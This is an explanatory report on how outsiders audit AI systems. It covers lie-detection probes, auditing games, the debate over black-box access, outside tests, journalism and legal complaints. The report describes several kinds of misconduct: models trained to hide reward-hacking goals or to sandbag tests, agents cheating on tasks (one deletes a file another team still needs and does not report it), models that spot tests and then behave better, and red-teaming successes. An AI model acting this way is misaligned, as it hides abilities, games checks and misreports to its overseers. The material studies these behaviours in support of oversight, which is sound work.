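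Goyal and colleagues then tried the same probes on unfamiliar kinds of lie, in which a model denied knowing the answer to a dangerous question, picked a wrong option for such a question or described its own character falsely. With full access and all the data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For wrong options, the probes scored 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral, no better than guessing, compared with 0.57 and 0.56 when they had only text and word probabilities. For the other kinds of lie, more access usually helped, and for Qwen's denials it raised the score from 0.63 to 0.87. More training data made the probes slightly worse on unfamiliar lies when they had access to hidden layers.

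The probes may have learned to detect the instruction to lie as much as the lying itself. If a model deceived users without being told to, there would be no such instruction to detect, and an auditor would have few confirmed examples to train a probe on.

### What word probabilities are worth in dollars

A company can change a model without changing the model's name. To detect such changes, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues repeatedly send a model the single letter "x" (*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, 2025). Each time, they request one token (a word or part of a word) and record the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly even when the model hasn't changed, so the researchers use a statistical test to compare their averages over time.

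The researchers tried this on 290 altered versions of five open models. Their method, which uses the probabilities, scored an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.88 for repeating 100 algebra questions and 0.67 for comparing longer samples of text. At the prices OpenAI charged for GPT-4.1, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year with the probabilities, $332 with the algebra questions and $146 with the longer samples.

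But these probabilities were available from only 23 percent of the model services that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers. Companies have some reason to withhold them, because researchers have used them to work out details of a model's internal design. An auditor also can't learn from the test what has changed or whether the change matters. The test would still be a cheap way for a regulator to learn that an earlier audit may be out of date.

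### Flaws that auditors can find from outside

Some audits work very well with queries alone. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models on data from a large stroke trial to predict how patients would fare. They then made 24 copies with one flaw each. Each copy either underestimated the risk for a group of patients, reversed the effect of a risk factor, or predicted a sudden jump in risk with no medical basis. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited all 32 models by inventing patients and reading the predictions.

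GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, and a run typically took 16 minutes. All three misses were on the model with the smallest reversed effect. When the researchers also gave it the weights of two models without flaws, its description of them reproduced 95.1 percent of the variation in their predictions, compared with 94.7 percent from queries alone. Liu and Yang's earlier *Computation, not weight access* (2026) also found that black-box access worked as well as white-box access on small simulated networks. Results there depended on whether the AI auditor could run calculations and how the researchers instructed it.

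False alarms were a bigger problem than missed flaws. Of the 1,089 reported problems that Liu and Yang could check, 60 percent failed a test the two had set in advance. Most of these were real features of the model but too small to count, while 15 percent of the 1,089 described something the researchers couldn't find in the model at all. GPT-6 Astra reported at least one problem in 21 of 24 audits of models without a planted flaw. A regulator who read only the top item on each list would nearly always see the planted flaw when there was one, but in 11 of those 21 audits the top item was something the researchers couldn't find in the model.

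Liu and Yang had also told GPT-6 Astra which three kinds of problem to report. A simple script they wrote with the same three kinds in mind found all 24 flaws. This is good evidence that outsiders can check a model for a known type of fault through queries, but much weaker evidence that they can identify risks when nobody has told them what the fault will look like.

### Searching for hidden behaviour

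In an auditing game, one group of researchers trains a model to misbehave in a secret way, and others try to discover how. Marks and others ran a well-known one in 2025. Their model had an objective related to "reward hacking", which means getting high scores in training without doing what the trainers wanted, and they had trained it to conceal this. Three of the four teams found the objective. Goyal and colleagues report that a team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team limited to ordinary queries failed.

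This result supports giving auditors deeper access, but only one team lacked it, and that team may have been unlucky or less skilled. The comparison also can't separate the value of the weights from that of the training data.

A later auditing game shows that deeper access doesn't guarantee success. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the UK AI Security Institute and its partners tested whether auditors could catch "sandbagging", when a model does worse on a test than it could. Sandbagging matters because companies and regulators use such tests to judge whether a model is dangerous. The auditors received five models, two of which were sandbagging. The other three were harmless but had odd habits meant to mislead the auditors.

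With 160 person-hours, and with tools for reading the models' activations as well as their answers, the auditors classified one of the five correctly. They then got 80 more person-hours and permission to train the models further, which raised their score to two out of five, still below the average expected from coin tosses. Training on a single correct answer restored the full ability of every sandbagging model. But it sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. Access to training was therefore more useful for measuring what a model can do than for proving that it had hidden an ability. With one team of auditors and so few models, the game can't give a reliable success rate.

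A successor study, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which made it possible to repeat the search thousands of times. The researchers built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and trained them not to admit it. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model and then made ten guesses about its planted behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

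The agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs using ordinary chat and 58.0 percent using the best tool. That tool had a second AI model write many different openings, which the audited model then continued as plain text instead of in the usual chat format. All the tools for reading or altering activations did worse than this one. One of them, which pushed models towards honesty, cut the success rate to 22.3 percent, partly because the models admitted to faults they didn't have and the agent wasted time on those. On some of the easier models, however, activation tools raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On the hardest group, the agent did worse with nine of the 12 tools than with chat alone.

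The best tool counts as black-box, but it needs control over the raw text that goes into the model, which a normal chat window doesn't give the public. The improvement from 35.5 to 58.0 percent therefore supports giving outsiders somewhat more than public access. The choice of agent may also explain much of the activation tools' poor results. Haiku 4.5 was one of Anthropic's smaller models, and it often ignored useful tools or misread their results. A stronger agent might get more from the same access.

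Other experiments had similar results. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński and others trained models to keep a secret. Tools that read the models' internals consistently beat plain questioning but did worse than other methods. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) reports audits of 108 models that researchers had "poisoned" by training them on corrupted data so that they misbehaved on a particular task. Access to the models' internal states did not improve the search for the affected task or the check for poisoning.

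### The case against black-box audits

Most of these experiments came after Casper, Ezell and colleagues made the best-known argument for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). They argue that a model can receive far more inputs than anyone could try, so queries can reveal faults but can't prove there are none. The results also depend on which questions the auditor thinks of. A developer who knows the questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault.

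Casper and colleagues also write that white-box access lets an auditor calculate which change to an input is most likely to make the model fail, instead of guessing. The auditor can also train the model a little further to see whether a dangerous ability that seemed to be gone comes back.

The manipulation experiment supports Casper and colleagues most clearly, because the yes-or-no answers gave the auditor no useful evidence. The sandbagging game supports their point about further training. The fairness and stroke experiments show that their title is too sweeping, since outputs can be enough to answer a question about outputs. The term "black-box" is also used loosely. *Localize-and-Detect* applies it to a method that relies on word probabilities, which Casper and colleagues would call "grey-box" access.

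They also claim that white-box audits are better at finding problems even in a system that will only run as a black box. *AuditBench* is evidence against this, at least for the tools and agent it tested. In principle, more access can't reduce what the best possible auditor would find, because an auditor with the weights can still send ordinary queries. But real auditors can waste time on misleading signals or trust a probe that detects only lies like those it was trained on.

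These experiments don't refute the argument that queries can't prove a model safe. They measure how often auditors find a planted fault, and an auditor who finds it may still miss others. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that the *AuditBench* models may well have had other faults before the researchers planted any.

Cen, one of the three researchers behind the access, data and compute experiments, earlier took a more modest position with Alur in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). They argued that a useful audit needs at least black-box access, because it provides evidence about the actual system, and asked when an auditor needs more. Goyal and colleagues now answer that rules should set access, data and compute together for each audit question. That is sensible, but they have tested only one question on large language models, so a regulator can't yet look up the right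 combination for an audit of, say, user manipulation.

Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access to training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. There is far less experimental evidence on this kind of access. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) cites an AI auditor that had each model's fine-tuning data and could query the model from before and after fine-tuning. It flagged the model in 56.2 percent of its audits of eight models fine-tuned to misbehave, at a threshold that gave 1 percent false alarms on harmless models. Without a matching test that withheld the data, it is unclear how much the data helped. Goyal and colleagues suggest adding documentation and logs to their framework, but they haven't yet measured how much either helps an auditor.

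## Outside tests of publicly available AI systems

Outsiders who test a product such as ChatGPT or Grok have no complete list of its faults to check their findings against, because nobody planted those faults for a test. In *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) wrote that civil society does most of the monitoring of AI after release, with limited capacity and restricted access to companies' information. Even so, a few outside tests have led directly to changes.

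### From a suspected harm to a published result

A consumer group that wants to know how often a chatbot recommends an unsafe dose of a painkiller first has to define the harm so narrowly that two people would score an answer the same way, for instance "any dose above the maximum on the packet". If it then words all its questions like a pharmacology exam, it will learn little about how the chatbot answers a tired parent. Real conversations would be the best source of questions, but the company holds those, so testers write their own or ask users to donate their chats.

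To estimate how often a chatbot fails, an outside group should draw questions at random from a pool that resembles real use. If the group only wants to find failures, it should pick the questions most likely to cause them, but the failure rate then applies only to those questions.

A chatbot chooses its words partly at random, so a group testing one asks each question several times, in a new conversation each time. The group records the date, settings and model version, and keeps every answer, because the company may update the model before anyone can repeat the test. It also has to choose between the consumer app and the paid interface for software developers (the API), which can give different answers because the app adds hidden instructions and filters. Many companies' terms restrict automated testing, and testers who ignore them may lose their accounts.

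People can score a few hundred answers by hand, ideally without knowing which product gave which answer. For many thousands, testers mostly have another AI model do the scoring and check a sample themselves. The model's mistakes matter most when the harm is rare. If 100 of 20,000 images are harmful, and the model catches all of them but wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest, it adds 199 false alarms, so about two-thirds of the flagged images are harmless. Checking every flagged image by hand removes the false alarms, but it doesn't find any harmful images that the model missed.

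Publishing a test's questions lets others repeat the test, but it also lets a company train its next model to answer them. Many testers therefore keep some or all of their questions private.

### How many queries a comparison needs

Suppose one chatbot gives unsafe answers 15 percent of the time and another 20 percent. The number of queries needed for each is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

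Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 percent, so if the chatbots had the same failure rate, the test would wrongly show a difference one time in 20. The 0.84 sets the power at 80 percent, so the test would detect a real gap of this size four times out of five. With failure rates of 0.15 and 0.20, n = 7.84 × 0.2875 / 0.0025, or about 900 queries per chatbot.

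| Failure rates to tell apart | Queries per chatbot |
|---|---|
| 15% and 30% | about 120 |
| 15% and 20% | about 900 |
| 15% and 17.5% | about 3,400 |

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that all five models in its cybersecurity tests had tried to cheat, for example by searching the internet for the solution. GPT-5.4 tried in 67 of 475 runs and GPT-5.5 in 54, according to the Chinese news report *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026). If the two models were equally prone to cheating, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in five. Confirming a difference of that size would take about 2,300 runs per model, and published rankings often rely on fewer. The gap between GPT-5.4, which tried to cheat in 14.1 percent of runs, and Claude Mythos Preview, at 7.8 percent, is much harder to attribute to chance.

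These calculations assume that every query provides independent evidence. Thirty questions asked 30 times each make 900 queries, but a chatbot that gets a question wrong once will probably get it wrong again. If r is the correlation between repeated answers to the same question and m is the number of repeats, the 900 queries provide only as much evidence as 900 / (1 + (m − 1)r) independent ones. If r is 0.5, that is about 58. Adding questions therefore usually helps more than adding repeats.

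### Why a breach is easier to prove than conformity

A chatbot that gives no unsafe answers in a test may still give some in use. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of n safe answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives p ≈ 3/n, the highest failure rate consistent with the test at 95 percent confidence. After 300 safe answers, the chatbot could still fail 1 percent of the time. After 3,000, it could fail 0.1 percent of the time, which would mean 100,000 unsafe answers a day for a product that answers 100 million such questions daily. The bound applies only to the kind of question the tester asked.

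One confirmed failure disproves a company's claim that its product never does something. An outsider with an ordinary account can therefore sometimes prove a breach in an afternoon, though no number of queries can prove that the product always complies.

The imbalance is smaller if the rule allows a certain failure rate. Under a limit of 1 percent, no failures in 300 random queries would be good evidence of compliance, and seven or more would be good evidence of a breach. One to six failures would be inconclusive. But few AI rules set such a limit. A company could carefully assess and reduce systemic risks, as the AI Act requires, and still sell a chatbot that sometimes gives a dangerous answer. Such an answer is a reason to investigate the company, but doesn't establish whether it broke the law.

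Bans on a specific product are easier to check. The EU's ban on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular "nudification" websites were still open to visitors in the EU the next day. Anyone with a browser could repeat that check, although a site that loads may have disabled the banned function. Proof of a breach also may not lead to enforcement. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament had warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper framework for enforcing the ban.

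### Gender Shades and the effect of naming companies

One of the most influential outside tests, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), examined three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photo. The researchers assembled portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries and sorted them by gender and skin tone. The programs misclassified at most 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women.

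Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that *Gender Shades* had not named (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019).

| Company | Named in *Gender Shades* | Error for darker-skinned women, first test | Error in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | No | not tested | 31.4% |
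| Kairos | No | not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies had released new versions within seven months. If the whole industry had been improving anyway, Amazon and Kairos should have done better than they did. This is good but not conclusive evidence that public naming helped, because there were only five companies, the named ones weren't chosen at random, and there were no earlier results to show how much Amazon and Kairos had improved.

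The companies' replies show how a result can be disputed. IBM tested its new version on a similar set of photos it had collected itself and reported an error of 3.5 percent for darker-skinned women, about a fifth of what Raji and Buolamwini measured. Amazon objected that the researchers had tested an outdated version of its product, and that guessing gender is a different task from recognising faces, the task police forces used the product for. In June 2020 IBM left the face recognition business and Amazon suspended police use of its product. Both decisions came during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, so the audits were at most one cause among several.

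### Abuse images in the LAION-5B dataset

LAION, a German non-profit, published LAION-5B, a list of links to 5.85 billion captioned images that developers used to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. For *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023), at the Stanford Internet Observatory, searched the list for child abuse images. Viewing such images is a crime, so Thiel shortlisted entries using LAION's own "unsafe" scores and used software to compare the images' digital fingerprints with those of known abuse material. The search found 3,226 suspected entries, of which outside checkers, including a Canadian child protection centre, confirmed 1,008.

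That is about one suspected entry in every 1.8 million. A random sample of 20,000 images would have had roughly a 1 percent chance of including any, so the targeted search made the discovery possible.

LAION took the dataset offline that month. In August 2024 it published a version without 2,236 links that Stanford and child protection groups had flagged. The test clearly caused this change, but the change came late. Developers had already trained models on the data, and withdrawing the dataset did not remove the copies people had downloaded. In 2021, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe had also reported pornography and images of rape in an earlier, smaller LAION dataset, and LAION released the larger one the following year.

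Thiel could do this work only because LAION had published its list. The companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini don't publish theirs.

### The DEF CON public red-teaming event

"Red-teaming" means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. In August 2023, about 2,200 people red-teamed language models at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. Eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, supplied models. Each participant had 50 minutes and could choose among 21 tasks, such as getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number.

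The participants succeeded in 15.5 percent of 17,469 conversations. This rate doesn't measure how often the models failed in normal use, because participants competed for points and picked their own tasks. Some successes were also debatable. One student got a model to say that 9 + 10 = 21, at first by telling it that this was an inside joke between them.

The organisers published the results without saying which company's model had failed at what, so outsiders can't tell whether any company fixed anything as a result. The event's clearest effect was on the practice of testing. One organiser, the non-profit Humane Intelligence, later ran a similar exercise with Singapore's government.

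### Counting Grok's images

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has its own account on the social network X. In late December 2025, large numbers of users began asking it to undress people in photos, and it posted the results publicly. Researchers could therefore measure what Grok was producing for users without prompting it themselves.

The non-profit AI Forensics published the first large count, *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), on 5 January. On 22 January, the *New York Times* published *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), which reported the newspaper's own estimate and one by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit.

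| Count | Period | Images examined | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 | People in minimal attire | 53% |
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | 525,000 | Sexualised images of women | at least 41% |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | 20,000, chosen at random | Sexualised images of anyone | 65% |

The shares differ mainly because the three counted different things. Sampling error in the CCDH figure is less than one percentage point, but the group's definition of "sexualised" included people in swimwear. None of the three could tell from the images whether the people shown had consented, but Bouchaud found that 95 percent of the posts calling on Grok were replies, nearly all written by someone other than the author of the original post.

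Bouchaud didn't claim to have a complete collection. CIR's *Grok’d* reports that prolific posters were responsible for a substantial part of the abuse, so a collection that happened to miss them would give a lower share. CCDH's random sample largely avoids this problem.

CCDH's most quoted figure is its estimate that Grok made about 23,000 sexualised images of likely children in those 11 days. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the raw count of 101 among the 20,000 sampled images, which was scaled up to the 4.6 million images Grok made in that period. According to Red Hot Cyber, an OpenAI model sorted the images, and staff checked all the images of children by hand. With only 101 cases, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

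In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) describes CCDH's figure as at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. But the figure is a central estimate, not a minimum, and CCDH's definition doesn't establish that every sexualised image is abuse material in the legal sense. Bouchaud was more careful and stated that the AI Forensics report offered no legal assessment.

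The order of events helps show whether the counts caused the official response. Most of the dates here come from a timeline in AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026). French authorities opened an investigation on 2 January, three days before the first count, after two members of parliament had raised the matter. On 8 January the European Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok. X limited image generation to paying users on 8 or 9 January, and Ofcom, the British regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January. Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research* reports that X announced on 14 January that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes.

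The *Times* and CCDH figures came out a week after that, so they can't have caused any of these steps. Bouchaud's count may have helped with the later steps, but victims were already complaining in public, and anyone on X could see the images. The counts showed how large the problem was, and Vergnolle was still citing CCDH's figure in December.

AI Forensics found that the share of Grok's images on X that showed people in minimal attire fell below 10 percent by 13 and 14 January. But on 15 January, 29 of CCDH's 101 images of children were still public, and Conger and colleagues found that Grok's own app and website still made sexual images. X and xAI did not answer the reporters' request for comment. Marsh reports in *Sexualized images on X* that X also blocked research by the non-profit AlgorithmWatch on the wider problem of such images.

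The legal response has been much slower. By October 2026 Ofcom had only reached the stage of deciding whether X had broken the law, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). The article also reports that Grok was still making sexualised images even when users wrote that the person had not consented. The Commission's investigation was still open in December. Vergnolle points out that none of the three annual risk reports X has produced under EU law mentions Grok as a risk.

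### Gray Swan's tracker of cheating agents

On 1 December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One of the tracker's 17 benchmarks measures how often AI agents (models that carry out tasks in several steps) cheat on ordinary work. Each model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

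Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8 percent of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash most, in 62.8 percent. In one scenario Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a file store shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. People would disagree about whether that was cheating or carelessness.

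The gap between the best and worst models is far too wide to be due to chance, but smaller differences are less certain. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 4.1 percent. Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0 percent. Gray Swan would need about 580 independent runs per model to tell those two rates apart. It repeated each variant of a scenario five times, but repeats of one scenario are not independent. With only 25 scenarios, a few unusual ones could also change the models' ranking.

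Scoring rules can change such results even more. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) compares audits of cheating on cybersecurity tasks. A US government institute found cheating in 0.3 percent of all logs from one set of tasks. Another study found it in 3.4 percent of successful runs, and Kouremetis found it in 37.1 percent. The figures have different denominators and come from different models and tasks, so they don't show a trend.

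Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they don't end up in training data, but this also makes it hard for anyone else, including a company with a bad score, to check the scoring. The tracker is only days old, so it is too early to see any effect. If scores improve, it will be hard to tell whether the tracker helped, because developers already had strong reasons to reduce cheating after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July.

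### Models that recognise a test

Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to distinguish test transcripts from real conversations. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored an AUROC of 0.83, not far below the human comparison group's 0.92. Today's models are much more capable and can probably do this better.

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with a customer, which makes a passing result even weaker evidence of conformity. A model may also treat an obviously invented scenario as a game and do something it wouldn't do in a real office, so a company can fairly object to a failure that appears only in an artificial setting. Testers can reduce both problems by including details typical of real work, such as ordinary file names and messy instructions, but they can't be sure the model won't recognise the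 test.

The Grok researchers didn't have this difficulty, because they counted pictures that ordinary users had requested. But most chatbot conversations are private, and outsiders can see them only if users share them.

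## Journalism, complaints and incident records

Private conversations with chatbots sometimes come to light after someone is harmed, because that person saved them or a family found them on a phone. Reporters also obtain internal files that testers could not get by questioning a chatbot. This evidence can establish what happened to one person or what a company allowed, but it is much less useful for estimating how often a harm occurs.

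### ProPublica and the COMPAS risk score

The COMPAS program scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of committing another crime. Broward County, Florida, used it mainly when deciding whom to release before trial. In 2016, ProPublica's *Machine Bias* accused the program of bias against black defendants.

The reporters at ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, never saw the program's code. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains that they chose Broward County partly because Florida has strong open-records laws, which they used to get the scores of all 18,610 people assessed there in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 people scored before trial and matched their names and birth dates with court and jail records to see who was arrested again within two years. The program's maker, Northpointe, used the same two-year period. The reporters checked 400 random cases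 and found errors in 3.75 percent.

The table uses ProPublica's counts for defendants with two full years of records. "Flagged" means COMPAS rated the person medium or high risk.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged, among those not arrested again | 45% | 23% |
| Not flagged, among those arrested again | 28% | 48% |
| Arrested again, among those flagged | 63% | 59% |

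ProPublica based its case on the two middle rows, while Northpointe based its defence on the last row, where a flag meant roughly the same chance of a new arrest whatever the defendant's race. The company would not share its calculations, which it called proprietary, according to Privacy International's *ProPublica analysis finds bias in COMPAS criminal justice risk scoring system*. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp also rejected the charge of bias in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. None of the three worked for Northpointe, though Lowenkamp worked for the administration of the federal courts, which had developed their own risk score.

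Later in 2016 Alexandra Chouldechova and, separately, Jon Kleinberg and two colleagues proved that a score generally can't satisfy both sides. Suppose that a share p of a group is arrested again, that a share v of the people flagged are arrested again, and that the score misses a share m of those who are. For every correct flag there are (1 − v)/v false ones, so the share of harmless people who get a flag is:

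f = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m)

If a risk score is right about the same share of the people it flags in two groups, and misses the same share of reoffenders in each, but the groups reoffend at different rates, then its false positive rates must also differ, unless it never raises a false alarm. In the whole Broward sample, 61.4 percent of the defendants COMPAS flagged reoffended, and it missed 37.4 percent of those who reoffended. If those figures had been the same for both races, COMPAS would still have wrongly flagged 42 percent of the black defendants who did not reoffend and 26 percent of the white ones. By this calculation, about three-quarters of the gap that ProPublica found would remain.

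So both sides had their numbers right, but they disagreed about which kind of error matters. However, the proof doesn't show that COMPAS is fair, because it takes the arrest rates as given. If the police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, a score that predicts arrests accurately will still be unfair. ProPublica had identified a risk, but it couldn't show that Northpointe had broken a rule, because no rule specified which measure of fairness the score had to meet.

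The method also depended on a public office holding the data. Open-records laws don't reach the chat logs of a private company.

### Meta's rules for its chatbots

In August 2025 Reuters reported on a leaked Meta document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which told staff and contractors what the company's chatbots were allowed to say (carried in Dawn as *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids*, 2025). The rules permitted romantic or sensual conversations with children, and in one approved example a chatbot praised the body of a shirtless eight-year-old. They also permitted a chatbot to argue that black people are less intelligent than white people.

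Before publishing, Reuters put its findings to Meta, which is normal practice in journalism and also a way to check that a document is real. Meta confirmed that it was. Reuters' questions also led Meta to remove the passages on romance with children before the story was published. Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters raised, and it declined to share the new version.

The *Wall Street Journal* had already reported that Meta's chatbots flirted with teenagers. A company can call such behaviour a malfunction, but the leaked document listed the legal, policy and engineering staff who had approved the rules, along with Meta's chief ethicist. Meta's spokesman called the examples erroneous and inconsistent with its policies, which is hard to reconcile with those approvals. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, found it frustrating that such documents are secret, because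 they are some of the best evidence of how to expect a chatbot to behave.

But rules that permit a conversation don't show how often it took place. Later coverage lost this distinction. CADE's *Political backlash mounts as Meta revises AI safety policies* says Reuters revealed that Meta's AI had held sexually explicit conversations with minors, but Reuters' new finding was that Meta's rules had allowed romantic ones.

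Senator Josh Hawley (2025) announced an investigation the day after the report and demanded every draft of the rules, the incident logs, and records of who decided to change the rules and when. A Senate committee can press for such records far harder than a reporter can. Ten days later, the attorneys general of 44 US states and territories warned Meta and other AI companies in a letter that they would "answer for it" if they knowingly harmed children (National Association of Attorneys General, 2025). CADE reports that Meta also planned to limit teenagers to AI characters focused on education and creativity.

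These steps clearly followed from the leak, since Hawley and the attorneys general both cited the reporting. The link to the Federal Trade Commission's order is weaker. Bloomberg Law's *Meta, OpenAI Face FTC Inquiry on Chatbot Impact on Kids* (2025) reports that the commission ordered seven chatbot makers to explain how they test and monitor their products' effects on children. Georgetown Law's *AI Companions & Harms to Children* lists the order among the responses to the report, but the order came four weeks later and may have had other causes.

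Officials had already warned Meta about its chatbots. Senator Edward Markey wrote to the company in September 2023, and many of the attorneys general complained in May 2025 about sexual content from its celebrity chatbots. The passages on children were still in Meta's rules in August 2025.

### Privacy complaints by noyb

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who has never been a public figure, asked ChatGPT who he was. It falsely answered that he had murdered two of his sons, had tried to kill the third and was serving 21 years in prison, though it got the number of his sons and his home town right. In March 2025 noyb, a privacy group in Vienna, took his case to the Norwegian data protection authority and publicised it in *AI hallucinations* (2025).

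To make a legal case out of a harm, a group has to connect the facts to a legal duty. In the complaint, noyb (2025) relied on Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which requires companies to keep personal data accurate and take "every reasonable step" to correct errors. Its evidence was a link to the saved conversation, the standard reply Holmen got when he complained to OpenAI, and OpenAI's admission that its output may be inaccurate. noyb asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the story and adjust the model, and suggested a fine. It didn't need to know how often ChatGPT invents crimes, because the law protects each person's data separately.

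OpenAI told Euronews (2025) that the complaint concerned an older version of ChatGPT and that it had since made answers more accurate by adding web search. noyb agrees that ChatGPT no longer repeats the story about Holmen but argues that the false data may still be inside the model.

In its complaint, noyb used only three numbered paragraphs to argue that OpenAI broke the law and twelve to argue that Norway should decide the case. It wanted to keep the case away from the regulator in Ireland, where OpenAI has its European office, and accused that regulator of "protection by inaction". But Ireland was leading the case by June 2025, and noyb still listed it as pending in November 2026, 20 months after filing.

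In April 2024 the privacy group noyb complained in Austria that ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure. Fortune (2024) identified him as Max Schrems, noyb's founder. OpenAI said it could block the date in some answers but couldn't correct it. The log in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* shows that the Austrian authority first tried to get the two sides to settle. The case reached a complaint-handling unit in Ireland in January 2025 and was still open that December.

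Such complaints can eventually succeed. In October 2026 Norway fined Xandr, an advertising company owned by Microsoft, €8.5 million over a complaint that noyb had filed in 2020. That month, 408 of the group's 890 cases were pending. Six years is especially long for a complaint about a chatbot, because the company will have replaced the model several times by then.

The Irish regulator's workload is also growing. AI makes a complaint easier to write without reducing the work of investigating it. *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI* (Brennan, 2026) reports that people now use AI to write their submissions, and that the commissioners have asked them to keep these short and to the point.

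### What the state lawsuits rely on

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI, each in a state court. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be too agreeable, that the chatbot can reinforce delusions and give dangerous medical advice, and that the company misled consumers about its safety. They want penalties, damages and changes to the product. Some also want the courts to restrict work on self-improving AI until a developer can show that the AI is aligned with human values. OpenAI answered that it already has parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate protections. In *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, Levy (2026) notes that Meta had earlier agreed to pay $18 billion to settle claims over children's safety.

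Florida had sued in June. The Florida Attorney General (2026) cites sources in footnotes, so readers can trace much of the evidence to its origin. Florida relies heavily on outsiders for its claims about ChatGPT's reliability and its effect on teenagers.

Some of the most serious evidence comes from families. Adam Raine, aged 16, died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. Florida quotes messages in which the chatbot encouraged him, which it takes from the August 2025 lawsuit over his death. Chat logs are strong evidence of what ChatGPT wrote, but lawyers for one side chose these extracts, and logs cannot establish how far the chatbot caused a death.

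Florida also cites outside tests. Researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate posed as teenagers, and ChatGPT typically gave them a brief warning followed by detailed plans for drug use, extreme diets or self-injury. In another study, the psychiatrist Andrew Clark found that 90 percent of the time, chatbots supported a depressed teenager's plan to stay in her bedroom for a month. That figure combines several chatbots, so it isn't a failure rate for ChatGPT. Florida overstates a third study, in which MIT researchers found that people who spent more time with ChatGPT over four weeks were lonelier. Lonely people may use it more.

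Journalists supplied other parts of the case. Florida draws on a *New Yorker* article, based on more than a hundred interviews, about OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. It also quotes conspiracy theories that the *Washington Post* found in a collection of 47,000 ChatGPT conversations, but does not say how common they were.

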